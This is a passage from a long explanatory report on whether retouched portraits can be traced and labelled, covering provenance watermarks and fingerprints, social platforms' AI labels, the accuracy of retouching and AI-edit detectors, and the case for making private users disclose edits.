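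One way to do this is with a watermark. The app hides a number in the pixels before the woman exports the portrait. A checker reads the number from any later copy and uses it to look up the record. The other way is with a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the picture. It is like a hash, except that similar pictures give similar codes. Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, so a repository can add existing portraits. In September 2026, C2PA's list of approved methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

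In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available watermarks and fingerprints on pictures they had cropped, compressed, filtered or otherwise altered. The best fingerprints identified up to 75.5% of the altered images while wrongly matching only one pair of unrelated pictures in ten million. The best fingerprint licensed for commercial use identified 65%. When they tried both methods on the same altered copies, at least one succeeded for 69% of the images, so a lost provenance record can often, but not always, be recovered.

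One wrong match in ten million sounds negligible until the repository is large. The average number of wrong matches for each search is the number of stored pictures times the error rate. Facetune and its two sister apps export about 60 million files a month. If a repository held one month's worth, and they were all pictures, a search would produce on average

$$60{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 6$$

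wrong matches. In practice the errors would probably cluster among pictures that look alike. Near-copies caused most of the wrong matches when Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a product catalogue, and twenty attempts at the same selfie are near-copies too. A wrong match is worse than none, because it attaches one person's editing history to another person's face.

Watermarks can also produce false alarms. The built-in detector for one family of watermarks, TrustMark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. The researchers recommend testing for the particular number that the checker expects. Suppose the hidden number has *n* binary digits. In an unmarked picture, each digit that the checker reads has an even chance of being right, so the chance of getting at least *k* right by luck is

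$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

If a watermark carries 100 binary digits and a checker requires 74 of them to match, a false match will occur less than once in a million tries, and the watermark can still be detected after a quarter of its digits are damaged. But the checker has to know which number to expect. A company can easily check whether a portrait came from its own app, because it knows the app's number. The check is harder for a friend with a stray screenshot, who first needs the lookup to suggest a candidate number.

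Watermarks and fingerprints can interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62% of the images no longer matched their earlier fingerprints. An app that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Fingerprints also raise a privacy problem, because attackers have reconstructed recognisable images from some kinds. If the record of the edited portrait contains such a fingerprint of the original, someone might be able to reconstruct roughly what the woman looked like before the edit.

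Even a correct match may not reveal the retouching. Suppose the phone signed the portrait and stored its record in a repository, and the woman then slimmed her waist in an app that doesn't sign. The fingerprint is designed to ignore small differences, so the search may well find the phone's record, which describes an unedited photograph. The edited picture's hash won't match that record, but C2PA expects a mismatch for most records recovered this way, because compression alone changes the hash. Her friends would see a genuine record of a photograph from 3 May and a failed hash, just as they would if she had only posted a smaller copy.

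## How platforms keep, drop or misread the record

When the woman uploads her portrait to Instagram, the platform receives the whole file, including the records that the phone and the two editing apps signed. Her friends see a smaller, more heavily compressed copy, which platforms make so that pictures load quickly. A provenance record can easily get lost in the copying.

### From upload to screenshot

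| Step | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Arrives with the file, unless earlier software discarded it | Arrives in the pixels |
| Resizing | Stops matching the picture | Usually survives moderate shrinking |
| Re-encoding | Disappears unless the platform writes it into the new file | Usually survives moderate compression, but grows weaker |
| Display | Stays hidden unless the platform shows a notice | Stays hidden unless the platform runs a matching detector and shows a notice |
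| Download | Comes with the file only if the platform kept it or added its own | Comes with the file if it survived the earlier steps |
| Screenshot | Disappears, because the phone makes a new picture | May survive, because the new picture looks the same |

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists re-encoding, file conversion and screen capture among the steps that can strip a signed record. The record may also be lost before upload. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that just saving a video between two services could remove the metadata many platforms rely on.

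Resizing alone breaks the link between a record and its picture. Shrinking a phone photograph of 3000 by 4000 pixels to a width of 1080 cuts it from 12 million pixels to about 1.6 million, and the hash in the record no longer matches. A platform therefore can't keep the record valid just by copying it into the smaller file. It would have to sign a new record of its own, as an editing app does.

It is easier for a platform to read the record at upload, show a notice beside the picture and discard the record than to keep it, but viewers then can't check the notice. Some platforms don't even show a notice. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

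Platforms have a good reason to delete some metadata. A file can include the photo's location, so a selfie taken at home could show strangers where the person lives. But a note that AI altered the picture reveals far less, and a platform could keep it while deleting the location.

### The "Made with AI" label

Meta's AI label grew out of a dispute over a video edited without AI. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looping one moment to make his behaviour look inappropriate. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip didn't break Meta's policy on manipulated media, because the editor had not used AI. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). That May, Meta began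 labelling posts "Made with AI" when users declared it or when its systems found standard AI signals in the file, but the Biden clip would not have had such signals.

Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs. One example in TechCrunch's *Meta is tagging real photos as ‘Made with AI,’ say photographers* (2024) was a picture of the Kolkata Knight Riders, an Indian cricket team. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, told TechCrunch that Instagram had labelled his picture even though he had unticked the option. He suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label. DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”* describes a labelled portrait of a man on Coney Island, which may have a similar explanation. The software apparently filled a sliver of one corner after the photographer straightened the picture.

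In tests for PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024), a writer used Adobe's Generative Fill to remove a speck from a film photograph of a beach, and Instagram labelled the image "Made with AI". Older Photoshop tools would have given the same result without a label. Instagram applied the same label when the writer used Generative Fill to replace a dog with a kitten. But it added no label when the writer removed a lamppost with another generative tool or replaced a sky with Photoshop's AI feature.

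Generative Fill wrote C2PA metadata into the file, but the lamppost tool, which was still in early release, did not. The label therefore depended on whether the photographer had used a tool that Adobe had already connected to its metadata system.

The photographers mainly objected that nobody cares which tool removed a rubbish bin if the result is the same. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) also criticised the blanket wording as unfair to the person who took the picture. Both complaints were reasonable, because the use of an AI tool is a poor measure of how much a picture has been altered. Removing a speck of dust got the same label as substituting an animal, and two identical pictures of a beach would have been labelled differently if only one had been edited with AI.

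Adobe told PetaPixel that platforms should reserve such labels for wholly generated pictures and let viewers open the full record of edited ones. Adobe sells generative editing tools, so it has an interest in keeping warnings off its customers' work. Its proposal would also have removed the label from the kitten picture.

Meta made its first concession in July 2024, when it replaced Instagram's "Made with AI" label with "AI info", as Lawler reported in *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. Meta's case study for Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, explains that the new wording was meant to cover content made or edited with AI. The new label is harder to call false, mainly because it tells the viewer less.

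In September 2024, Meta kept the label on posts it detected as AI-generated, but for pictures that had only been edited with AI, it moved the notice to the post's menu, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

Hardly anyone was likely to learn that a picture had been edited, because they would have had to open a menu without any prompt. Users rarely acted even on labels they could already see. By Meta's count, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels over a trillion times in 29 days that October, and users tapped or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 views.

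The change spared the photographer who had removed a speck of dust, but it also hid the notice about the kitten. Meta still treated every AI edit alike. To tell them apart, it would have needed to know what the tool had changed, but C2PA lets apps leave most of that out.

False labels have continued. By September 2026 users were finding Instagram's "AI Content" label on photographs after removing the background in the design app Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, does not establish the cause but suggests that Meta may be misreading metadata. It also warns that people learn to ignore the labels when they appear on ordinary holiday photographs.

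### Meta's rule since December 2026

Early in 2026, Meta still required users to label only realistic video and audio. On 2 December it extended the requirement to still images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026), an AI-made picture now needs a label if someone "could reasonably mistake" it for a real photo. Meta exempts obvious cartoons and posts with only minor AI edits, which it says include beauty filters, background blur and colour correction.

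A headshot that Facetune generates from selfies clearly needs the label, but the woman's street portrait probably doesn't. Meta's examples don't mention slimming a body, but most users would count it as a beauty edit. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that minimally altered images are exempt. The examples set no limit on how strong a beauty filter may be, which is odd because Meta has just agreed to block the most drastic face filters for teenagers.

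If a picture needs a label and lacks one, Instagram stops recommending it, though existing followers can still see it. Instagram can also stop recommending anything from accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Losing recommendations would hurt an influencer but make almost no difference to a woman posting for her friends. Unlike the AI Act's labelling duty, the penalty applies whether or not the user earns money from the account.

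Instagram promises that a label won't reduce a picture's reach, and KBY Technologies argues that this removes the main reason not to disclose. But a private user may care more about what people think of her, and McGill University's experiment suggests that a label could lower their opinion of her.

Instagram explains the change by saying that people who see realistic content "want to know whether it was made with AI". It concedes that its systems will sometimes be wrong, and users can ask for a review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stricter enforcement could bring more false labels.

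Instagram now tells users before they post if it detects signs of AI in a picture and, if possible, names the tool that added them. People often don't realise that an app has used AI, so the notice may help them disclose it or find out why an ordinary edit has triggered a label.

Instagram has also introduced a "camera capture" label, similar to PetaPixel's 2024 suggestion that it verify untouched photographs instead of looking for AI. So far the label covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera, which excludes those from a Leica that adds a digital signature to every photo. Instagram warns that a picture without the label isn't necessarily AI.

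Advertisements have separate rules. Meta labels advertising images that its own generative tools created or materially edited, though the label sometimes appears only in the advertisement's menu. Even if the jeweller paid to promote the portrait, that rule would not cover a waist slimmed in Facetune, which is not a Meta tool.

### TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest

Other platforms also leave most beauty edits alone.

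| Platform | What the user must declare | Beauty edits | Where the notice appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | AI images that people could mistake for real photos | Beauty filters exempt | On the post; for pictures only edited with AI, in the menu as of early 2026 |
| TikTok | AI content showing realistic scenes or people | Probably exempt if minor | On the post |
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Beauty filters exempt | Below a long video or on a short one; for slight alterations, in the expanded description |

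TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* sets out the requirement to label realistic AI content. A 2024 TikTok support page described significant editing as going beyond "minor corrections or enhancements", for example by making someone appear to dance. Smoothing skin would surely count as a minor enhancement, and slimming a waist probably would too. TikTok (2025) said it also used detection models and C2PA metadata to apply its rule, and was testing an invisible watermark.

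YouTube doesn't require disclosure of edits that are "primarily aesthetic" and don't mislead viewers about what happened. Because this test is about events, an edit to someone's face will rarely fail it. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* also exempts the use of AI to create or improve a thumbnail, the still picture meant to persuade people to click on a video. A vlogger could apparently use AI to make her face look ten years younger in the thumbnail without disclosing it.

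YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) explains that prominent labels give viewers context at a glance. Labels for slight alterations go in the expanded description, which avoids cluttering the screen, but few people will read them there. Since May 2026, YouTube has labelled videos automatically when it detects significant realistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared.

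According to its help page, YouTube can add an AI label to anything that contains C2PA metadata, and creators can't remove the label. Read literally, this would include footage made without AI on a camera that signs its recordings. Under the narrower wording of the announcement, the label is permanent only if the metadata indicates that AI generated all of the content.

Snapchat uses automatic detection to identify AI content, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. Sending it a signed portrait may not help much, because The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found no apparent link between Snapchat and the Content Credentials effort. Snapchat also lets teenagers use beauty filters, which TikTok restricts for under-18s, NPR reports.

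Pinterest announced in April 2025 that it would use Content Credentials to label AI images. It also has a "see fewer" control for people who want less AI content, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*. The control can work only on pictures that Pinterest recognises as AI, so it probably hides marked pictures more reliably than unmarked ones.

### Audits with fully generated content

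In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms using their default settings. None of the platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, and it did so in the description, which viewers had to open. The test used only one video, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of the record on all eight platforms.

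In a larger test that month, Indicator published 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with over 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

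Many of these failures occurred because platforms looked for the wrong kind of metadata. IPTC (2026) explains that Google and OpenAI put the statement about AI inside a C2PA record, while Meta's generator puts it in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC maintains. LinkedIn read only C2PA, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata, but not the more complex C2PA record that Google used. Each platform therefore recognised two of the three generators, which fits its score of 67%.

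Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata field, although PetaPixel's tests in 2024 had linked its labels to C2PA metadata. It still missed some images from Meta's own generator. Meta now says its detection relies on both standards. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both the ordinary field and the C2PA metadata, which would be an easy improvement even if platforms changed nothing.

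Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results and said that labelling would improve over time. Google told The Washington Post that adoption would take time. That was a fair answer for a new standard, but it is less convincing when a platform fails to read a simple statement that its competitors can read. Starting in January 2027, California will require platforms to show provenance data, which will make it harder for them to leave such failures unfixed.

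AI Forensics looked at AI pictures already on the platforms instead of uploading its own. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but that was only three of 13 posts. This method comes closer to what viewers see because it includes pictures from tools that never added a mark.

### Why edited photographs are harder to audit

All of these audits used or counted AI-generated content, which is the easier case because the generator can record that it made the whole picture, and every platform's rules call for a label if the result looks real. For retouched photographs, the evidence is PetaPixel's few tests from 2024 and the complaints about Canva in 2026. These show that both kinds of error happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

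An auditor running a larger test would need to make each edit separately to the same portrait, in apps that sign their edits and apps that don't, and upload every version to every platform. Before counting mistakes, the auditor would also have to decide which versions should be labeled. Under its own rule, Meta would be correct to leave the smoothed-skin version unlabeled, but its published examples don't make clear whether the slimmed-waist version needs a label.

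## How well retouching can be detected without a record

If a friend takes a screenshot of the woman's portrait, a stranger may later see it with no record attached and no readable watermark. Only the pixels can then show that she smoothed her skin or slimmed her waist. The stranger can look for signs of editing or run the picture through a detector, which is software that analyzes the pixels to estimate whether someone altered or generated the picture.

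### Airbrushed faces

MacCallum and Widdows took their figure, that more than half of viewers missed airbrushing, from a conference talk by three psychologists, Nightingale, Wade and Watson. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), published after the talk, reports two online experiments with 1,366 people in total. Each person judged ten photographs, five original and five altered, with no time limit. Each altered photograph had a different kind of change: airbrushing, an added or removed object, impossible geometry, an impossible shadow, or all four at once. Airbrushing meant whitening teeth, brightening eyes, or removing spots, wrinkles or sweat.

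In the first experiment, people recognised 60% of the altered pictures and correctly accepted 72% of the originals. The second used new photographs taken by one of the researchers, which ruled out earlier editing by someone else. People recognised 65% of the altered pictures but accepted only 58% of the originals. In both experiments, guessing would have given 50% for each kind of picture.

A follow-up by Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2022), *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images*, gives a figure for airbrushing. In its second experiment, people recognised only 40% of the airbrushed photographs as altered, compared with 80% of those with an added or removed object. The same people also called 42% of the untouched photographs altered, so the 40% may not reflect any skill at detecting airbrushing.

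The follow-up showed the second set of pictures to 15,873 people aged 15 to 75. Depending on age group, they recognised 67% to 69% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 48% to 52% of the originals. Some had first watched a one-minute video about the five kinds of alteration. Among people under 31, the video raised the recognition rate from 67% to 71%, but it didn't reliably help people over 60 tell altered pictures from originals. Participants of all ages were often too confident in their answers. Many checked the direction of shadows, which didn't help. Those who looked for repeated patterns, or for colours and brightness that didn't match, did somewhat better. A lightly smoothed cheek offers neither clue, though a pimple covered with copied skin might leave a repeated pattern.

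Larger edits are also easier to notice. In the second experiment of 2017, the amount an alteration changed the pixels had a correlation of 0.80 with how often people noticed it, across the 30 altered pictures. *Your face looks the same as before, only prettier* tested skin smoothing at several strengths. Participants knew they were looking for changes, yet they reported a difference at better than chance only at full strength. They already judged the smoothed faces more beautiful at 30%, so a retoucher who stops there gets much of the benefit with little risk that anyone will notice.

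### From measuring retouching to finding it

Early software had the advantage of working from both the original and the retouched photograph. Kee and Farid (2011), in *A Perceptual Metric for Photo Retouching*, calculated how far the two differed. Their method estimates geometric changes, in effect recovering the shift *d(p)* that a tool like Reshape applies at each point. It also estimates photometric changes, such as blurring and altered contrast. According to their patent, *Perceptual Rating Of Digital Image Retouching*, the software reduces these changes to averages and standard deviations for parts of the body, which a statistical model then converts into one rating.

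Kee and Farid checked the software's ratings by having 390 people judge 468 before-and-after pairs, most of them from the websites of professional retouchers, according to Live Science's *'Perfect' Celebrity Photos to Get Reality Check*. The software's ratings agreed well with the people's judgments. A published rating would have given viewers far more information than the word "retouched", and Kee and Farid hoped it might discourage the most extreme retouching. But the software could rate a photo only if someone supplied the original.

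Eight years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* that one kind of edit, the warping of a face, could be detected without the original photograph. They used scripts to warp many faces with Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool and trained a neural network on the results. The network detected warping better than human viewers did, showed where the face had changed, and also worked on pictures that an artist had altered by hand. In some cases it could reverse the warp and approximately restore the original face.

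The result is impressive, but the training covered only one tool and only faces, so it would not help with a slimmed waist. Warping is also easier to reverse than other edits, because it mostly moves detail around, whereas smoothing averages detail away.

### Filters from an unfamiliar app

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *RetouchingFFHQ*, a benchmark for detecting beauty filters, by running 58,158 portraits through the commercial retouching services of three Chinese companies, Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba. This produced 652,568 retouched versions. The edits were skin smoothing, whitening, eye enlarging and "face lifting", a geometric change that is the closest of the four to narrowing a jaw. Each edit was applied at slight, medium and heavy strengths. *Label-guided Facial Retouching Reversion* (2024) notes that most earlier detectors could only determine whether a face had been retouched.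 *RetouchingFFHQ* also tests whether a detector can identify which edits were made and how strong they were.

Smoothing was much easier to detect than reshaping. One standard network, DenseNet121, found 92% of the smoothing in the Megvii pictures but only 53% of the face lifting. Another, ResNet50, found 88% of the smoothing and 4% of the face lifting. Detectors like these would do worse on reshaping, which regulators worry about more.

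The harder test was detecting edits made with a different company's filter. The table shows how often the best network found each edit in Tencent's pictures after training only on Megvii's, and after training on Tencent's own.

| Edit in Tencent's pictures | Trained on Megvii | Trained on Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Eye enlarging | 78% | 94% |
| Face lifting | 38% | 90% |
| Skin smoothing | 9% | 99.7% |
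| Whitening | 4% | 98% |
| Every edit in the picture | 20% | 93% |

A detector that is nearly perfect on one company's smoothing can thus miss nine out of ten examples of another's. The same network scored 61% on Alibaba's pictures without retraining, though each of those had only one edit to find. Ying and colleagues raised the overall figure for Tencent's images from 20% to 91% with a short period of extra training on about 15% of them. Anyone running such a detector would therefore need fresh samples from every popular app, and more whenever an app changed its filters.

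Compression and blur also make retouching harder to detect. The researchers blurred half of their test pictures slightly and saved half as JPEGs of fairly high quality. A network trained on similarly degraded pictures found every edit in 52% of Megvii's retouched images, compared with 28% for one trained only on clean pictures. Social platforms often compress pictures more heavily, and taking a screenshot processes them again.

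Real portraits are also more varied than the benchmark's. Before retouching anything, the team removed about 12,000 of the 70,000 source pictures, including those with poor light, heavy make-up, partly hidden faces or an existing filter. That made sense for building a clean dataset, but a detector on Instagram would regularly have to process such pictures.

### Traces of a generative edit

Detectors of generative edits mainly look for patterns that AI models tend to leave in fine detail, such as texture that is too regular, or for a region that doesn't match its surroundings. A camera sensor leaves faint noise across a photograph, partly because some of its pixels are slightly more sensitive than others, and compression leaves a regular grid. If the woman uses AI to fill the gap where the passer-by was, the new piece of street may lack both the noise and the grid.

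This works best if the app changes only the gap. Many AI editors instead convert the whole picture into a compact code, alter the code, and decode it into a new picture. In the original Stable Diffusion, a well-known image model, a 512 by 512 pixel picture contains 786,432 numbers, while its code contains only 16,384. The decoder has to rebuild fine detail everywhere, so the woman's untouched face acquires the same traces as the invented street. A detector of AI patterns may then flag the entire portrait, and one that looks for a mismatched region may find none. An app can avoid this by pasting the original pixels back outside the gap, but a viewer can't tell whether it did.

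Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to use this difference in *Beyond Real or Fake*, a paper from Google and the University of British Columbia. Their detector, 2CAP, combines a network trained to recognise traces of cameras and editing with another that represents what the picture shows. A local AI edit should disturb the camera traces across the whole picture but change the content in only one place. The team tested 2CAP on 3,200 pictures, 800 of each of four kinds. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of each kind that the detector found with the share of its verdicts for that kind that were right. A perfect score is 1.

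| Kind of picture | Both networks | Camera traces only | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.628 |
| Photograph with a local AI edit | 0.899 | 0.811 | 0.707 |
| Wholly synthetic | 0.926 | 0.815 | 0.874 |
| Retouched with AI | 0.964 | 0.767 | 0.914 |

The 0.964 for retouching doesn't show how well Facetune edits can be detected, because it was measured on pictures in which AI had changed the background blur, colour temperature, focal length or motion blur, rather than narrowed jaws or slimmed waists. All of these pictures came from a single dataset. Retouching of this kind is supposed to leave the scene unchanged, yet the content network recognised it better than the camera network did. The content network may have responded to visible blur and colour, or simply to the kinds of scenes in that dataset. Li and colleagues warn that uneven sources could distort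 the results.

They also tested the detectors on pictures from a collection that neither stage of training had used. 2CAP gave an AI picture a higher AI score than a real one about 86% of the time. Two older detectors reached 94% and 99.6% on the same pictures, although both had done far worse than 2CAP at telling the four kinds apart. The detector that does best on one test can therefore do worse than others on the next.

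### Pictures that people have actually shared

In most test sets, the researchers made the fakes themselves. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated in public, found through news reports, fact-checks and social posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It includes screenshots and compressed copies if the picture was still legible, so it is a better guide than a test on clean files to how well detectors work on shared images, though it doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

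Ten specialised visual detectors found an average of 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Each did worse on this test than its average on eight other benchmarks, with the share of AI images found falling by 21 to 70 percentage points. General-purpose AI models that accept pictures did better, finding 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 6% of the genuine photographs. The best overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash, found 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

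General-purpose models would lose some of that advantage on a private portrait. They can draw on facts about the world, and one rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. They also benefit from the text around a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts down to the image itself, the share of AI images that Gemini found fell from 78% to 60%, and the share that GPT-5.6-sol found fell from 62% to 34%. For the woman's portrait, a model would have no news reports about her waist and no fact-checker's caption to use.

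Twenty of the edited pictures could be compared with their originals, 18 photographs in all. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as evidence that a fire hazard was gone, which is technically the same edit as removing the passer-by. The researchers found that most detectors missed some of the local changes in these pairs, even though they correctly accepted the originals. Twenty pictures are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a detector can pass an edited photograph because nearly all of the scene is real.

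### With the original at hand

Retouching is much easier to detect if the friend who took the portrait still has the original file. Anyone with both versions can overlay them on a screen, and Kee and Farid's method could measure the difference.

Software can still get the comparison wrong. Li and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models 400 pairs of pictures and asked what had changed. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named the right type of change 84% of the time, and 90% after the researchers supplied 2CAP's similarity scores and a map of the areas that didn't match. Newer models might do better. The map can miss removals, because it highlights parts of the suspect picture that have no counterpart in the original. If the woman removes a man from a street, the patch of street that replaces him matches the rest of the street in the original.

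*EditTrack*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is a method for determining whether a suspicious image derives from a known photograph and, if so, which AI model made the edit. The software writes a caption for each picture and combines the captions into an editing instruction. It then has every candidate model apply that instruction to both pictures. If one of those models made the suspicious image, its new versions should closely resemble that image, while other models' versions should differ more. With five candidates, this produces ten new pictures. The software compares each with the suspicious image in six ways, and a classifier turns the 60 resulting numbers into a verdict.

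Jiang and colleagues report that their method was consistently highly accurate in tests with five editing models and six datasets, and that it outperformed five alternatives. It suits an artist who suspects that someone has turned her painting of a dog into one of a cat. It looks less suited to a beauty edit that changes a woman's waist, since a captioning model might describe both versions of the portrait as "a woman on a street" and so leave that change out of the instruction. It also cannot identify a model that is not on its list, or an edit made by hand.

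*Label-guided Facial Retouching Reversion* describes another approach, which compares a possibly retouched portrait with a separate, unretouched photograph of the same person. Someone checking a dating profile might find such a photograph on a friend's account. But faces look different from different distances and angles, and people gain and lose weight, so a narrower jaw in one picture would be weak evidence of an edit.

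All of these methods need a picture that a stranger usually doesn't have. Norway avoids the problem in advertising by making the advertiser prove that nobody retouched the model.

### Ten thousand posts

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts contain an edit that the user has to disclose. A detector catches 90% of them, which is 180, and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 posts, which is 490. The share of its flags that are right is

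$$\frac{180}{180 + 490} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three out of four flagged users would have had nothing to disclose, because the 5% error rate applies to 9,800 posts and the 90% success rate applies to only 200. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 20 of the 9,800 posts, or 0.2%.

These rates are invented and generous. The next table repeats the calculation with the averages from *WildAIGC-Bench*, on the rough assumption that detectors would do as well on portraits as on news pictures.

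| Detector | Edits caught, of 200 | Posts wrongly flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Average of ten visual detectors | 55 | 1,137 | 5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 120 | 154 | 44% |

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common disclosable edits are. If a rule as strict as Norway's applied to everyone and 6,000 of the 10,000 posts broke it, the hypothetical detector would correctly flag 5,400 of them and wrongly flag 200 others, so 96% of its flags would be right. Fewer posts would break a narrower rule that covered only serious edits, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

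A platform could have people review flagged posts instead of labelling them automatically. In the invented example, flagged posts are about 13 times as likely as posts in general to contain a disclosable edit, so checking only those would save a lot of work. But the reviewers would have to decide from the picture alone, and people in the experiment judged 42% of untouched photographs to be altered. To do much better, reviewers would need the original or some other evidence.

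Raising the score at which a detector flags a post would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more edits. One visual detector in *WildAIGC-Bench* wrongly flagged under 2% of genuine photographs, but it found only 23% of the AI images.

### Honest photographs from a phone

False alarms are especially likely with phone pictures, because the phone has already made some of the changes that detectors are designed to find. Noise reduction weakens the sensor's noise, sharpening changes edges, and AI zoom can add generated detail before the owner opens an editing app. A detector that finds weak camera traces in the portrait can't show whether Facetune or the phone weakened them. Li and colleagues note that their own camera score can also fall because of processing that doesn't involve generative AI.

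2CAP identified camera photographs less well than any other kind of image, with an F1 score of 0.836. It also had trouble with VISION, a collection of phone and tablet pictures that it hadn't been trained on. Of the eleven methods the researchers measured, 2CAP gave probabilities that were furthest from the truth. Its retouched class includes photographs whose backgrounds were blurred by AI, and a phone's portrait mode also blurs backgrounds by software. If the woman took a picture in that mode and didn't edit it, a detector could still label it retouched.

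The errors would probably affect some people more than others. If a phone model's processing resembles an edit, its owners could be falsely flagged repeatedly. Telling them to stop retouching would not help, because the processing causes the flags, and they may not be able to turn it off.

### AI traces on an unchanged face

Even if the detector is right that AI processed the portrait, the woman may only have removed litter from the pavement. If the app re-encoded the whole picture, there will be AI traces on her cheeks and jaw too, although neither has visibly changed. A jaw that she narrowed by hand should have no such traces. A platform that labelled faces on this evidence would repeat the mistake of Instagram's "Made with AI" label.

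Li and colleagues argue that a modification doesn't by itself make a picture false, and that whether it is acceptable depends on the claim the picture supports and the policy that applies. They tested this approach with an invented policy that rejected, among other things, changes to people's features and the addition or removal of people. An AI model described the difference between two pictures, and a simple set of rules then accepted or rejected the edit. With GPT-4o and 2CAP's scores, the decisions matched human verdicts for 98% of the 400 pairs. Accepting every edit would have matched 91%, so the system's accuracy on rejections is a better measure. It caught 94% of the edits that people had rejected, and 87% of its rejections matched human verdicts.

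This is a promising way to judge materiality, but it compared each edited picture with its original. With only one picture, software has to estimate what the person looked like before any retouching. Ying and colleagues noticed this difficulty when they examined their retouched portraits by eye. Large eyes can suggest an eye-enlarging filter, but they may be in proportion to a face that is large in the frame. Some people also naturally have large eyes or a narrow jaw, and a detector that has learned to associate those features with filters could flag their unretouched portraits.

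## Whether private users should have to disclose

Detectors miss many edits and flag many honest pictures, so a rule that made private users disclose their retouching would depend mostly on their own honesty. It would also need a justification. The argument for extending disclosure to them has five premises:

1. Viewers treat a photograph as evidence of how someone looked.
2. Undisclosed retouching misleads them about something that matters.
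3. Disclosure corrects the mistake.
4. It is reasonable to make somebody disclose.
5. The gain to viewers outweighs the cost to the privacy and expression of the person in the picture.

Each premise is true of some pictures, but the argument works only if all five are true of the same one.

### Viewers who already expect editing

If everyone assumes that people edit their selfies, a slimmed waist can hardly deceive anybody. The California Association of Realtors made a similar argument about houses when it opposed a disclosure bill, writing that all buyers understand that agents and sellers "will try to present the property in the best light" (statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 723 (Pellerin)*, 2025).

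But a viewer who expects selfies in general to be edited still can't tell whether a particular one was. Someone who mentally adds a little to every waist will misjudge both the friend who changed nothing and the friend who changed a lot. In a 2019 report by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, 12% of those asked said they had edited pictures of themselves in the previous year to change their face or body shape. The figure is old and some people may not have admitted to editing, but if it was even roughly right, suspecting every selfie was unfair to most people.

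Viewers also still care whether a picture is real, which suggests that they still treat photographs as evidence. Paul Melcher, who writes about visual technology for Kaptur, quotes a Meta study in which people worried less about whether AI had made or altered a picture than about whether it was "real".

### Make-up and flattering light

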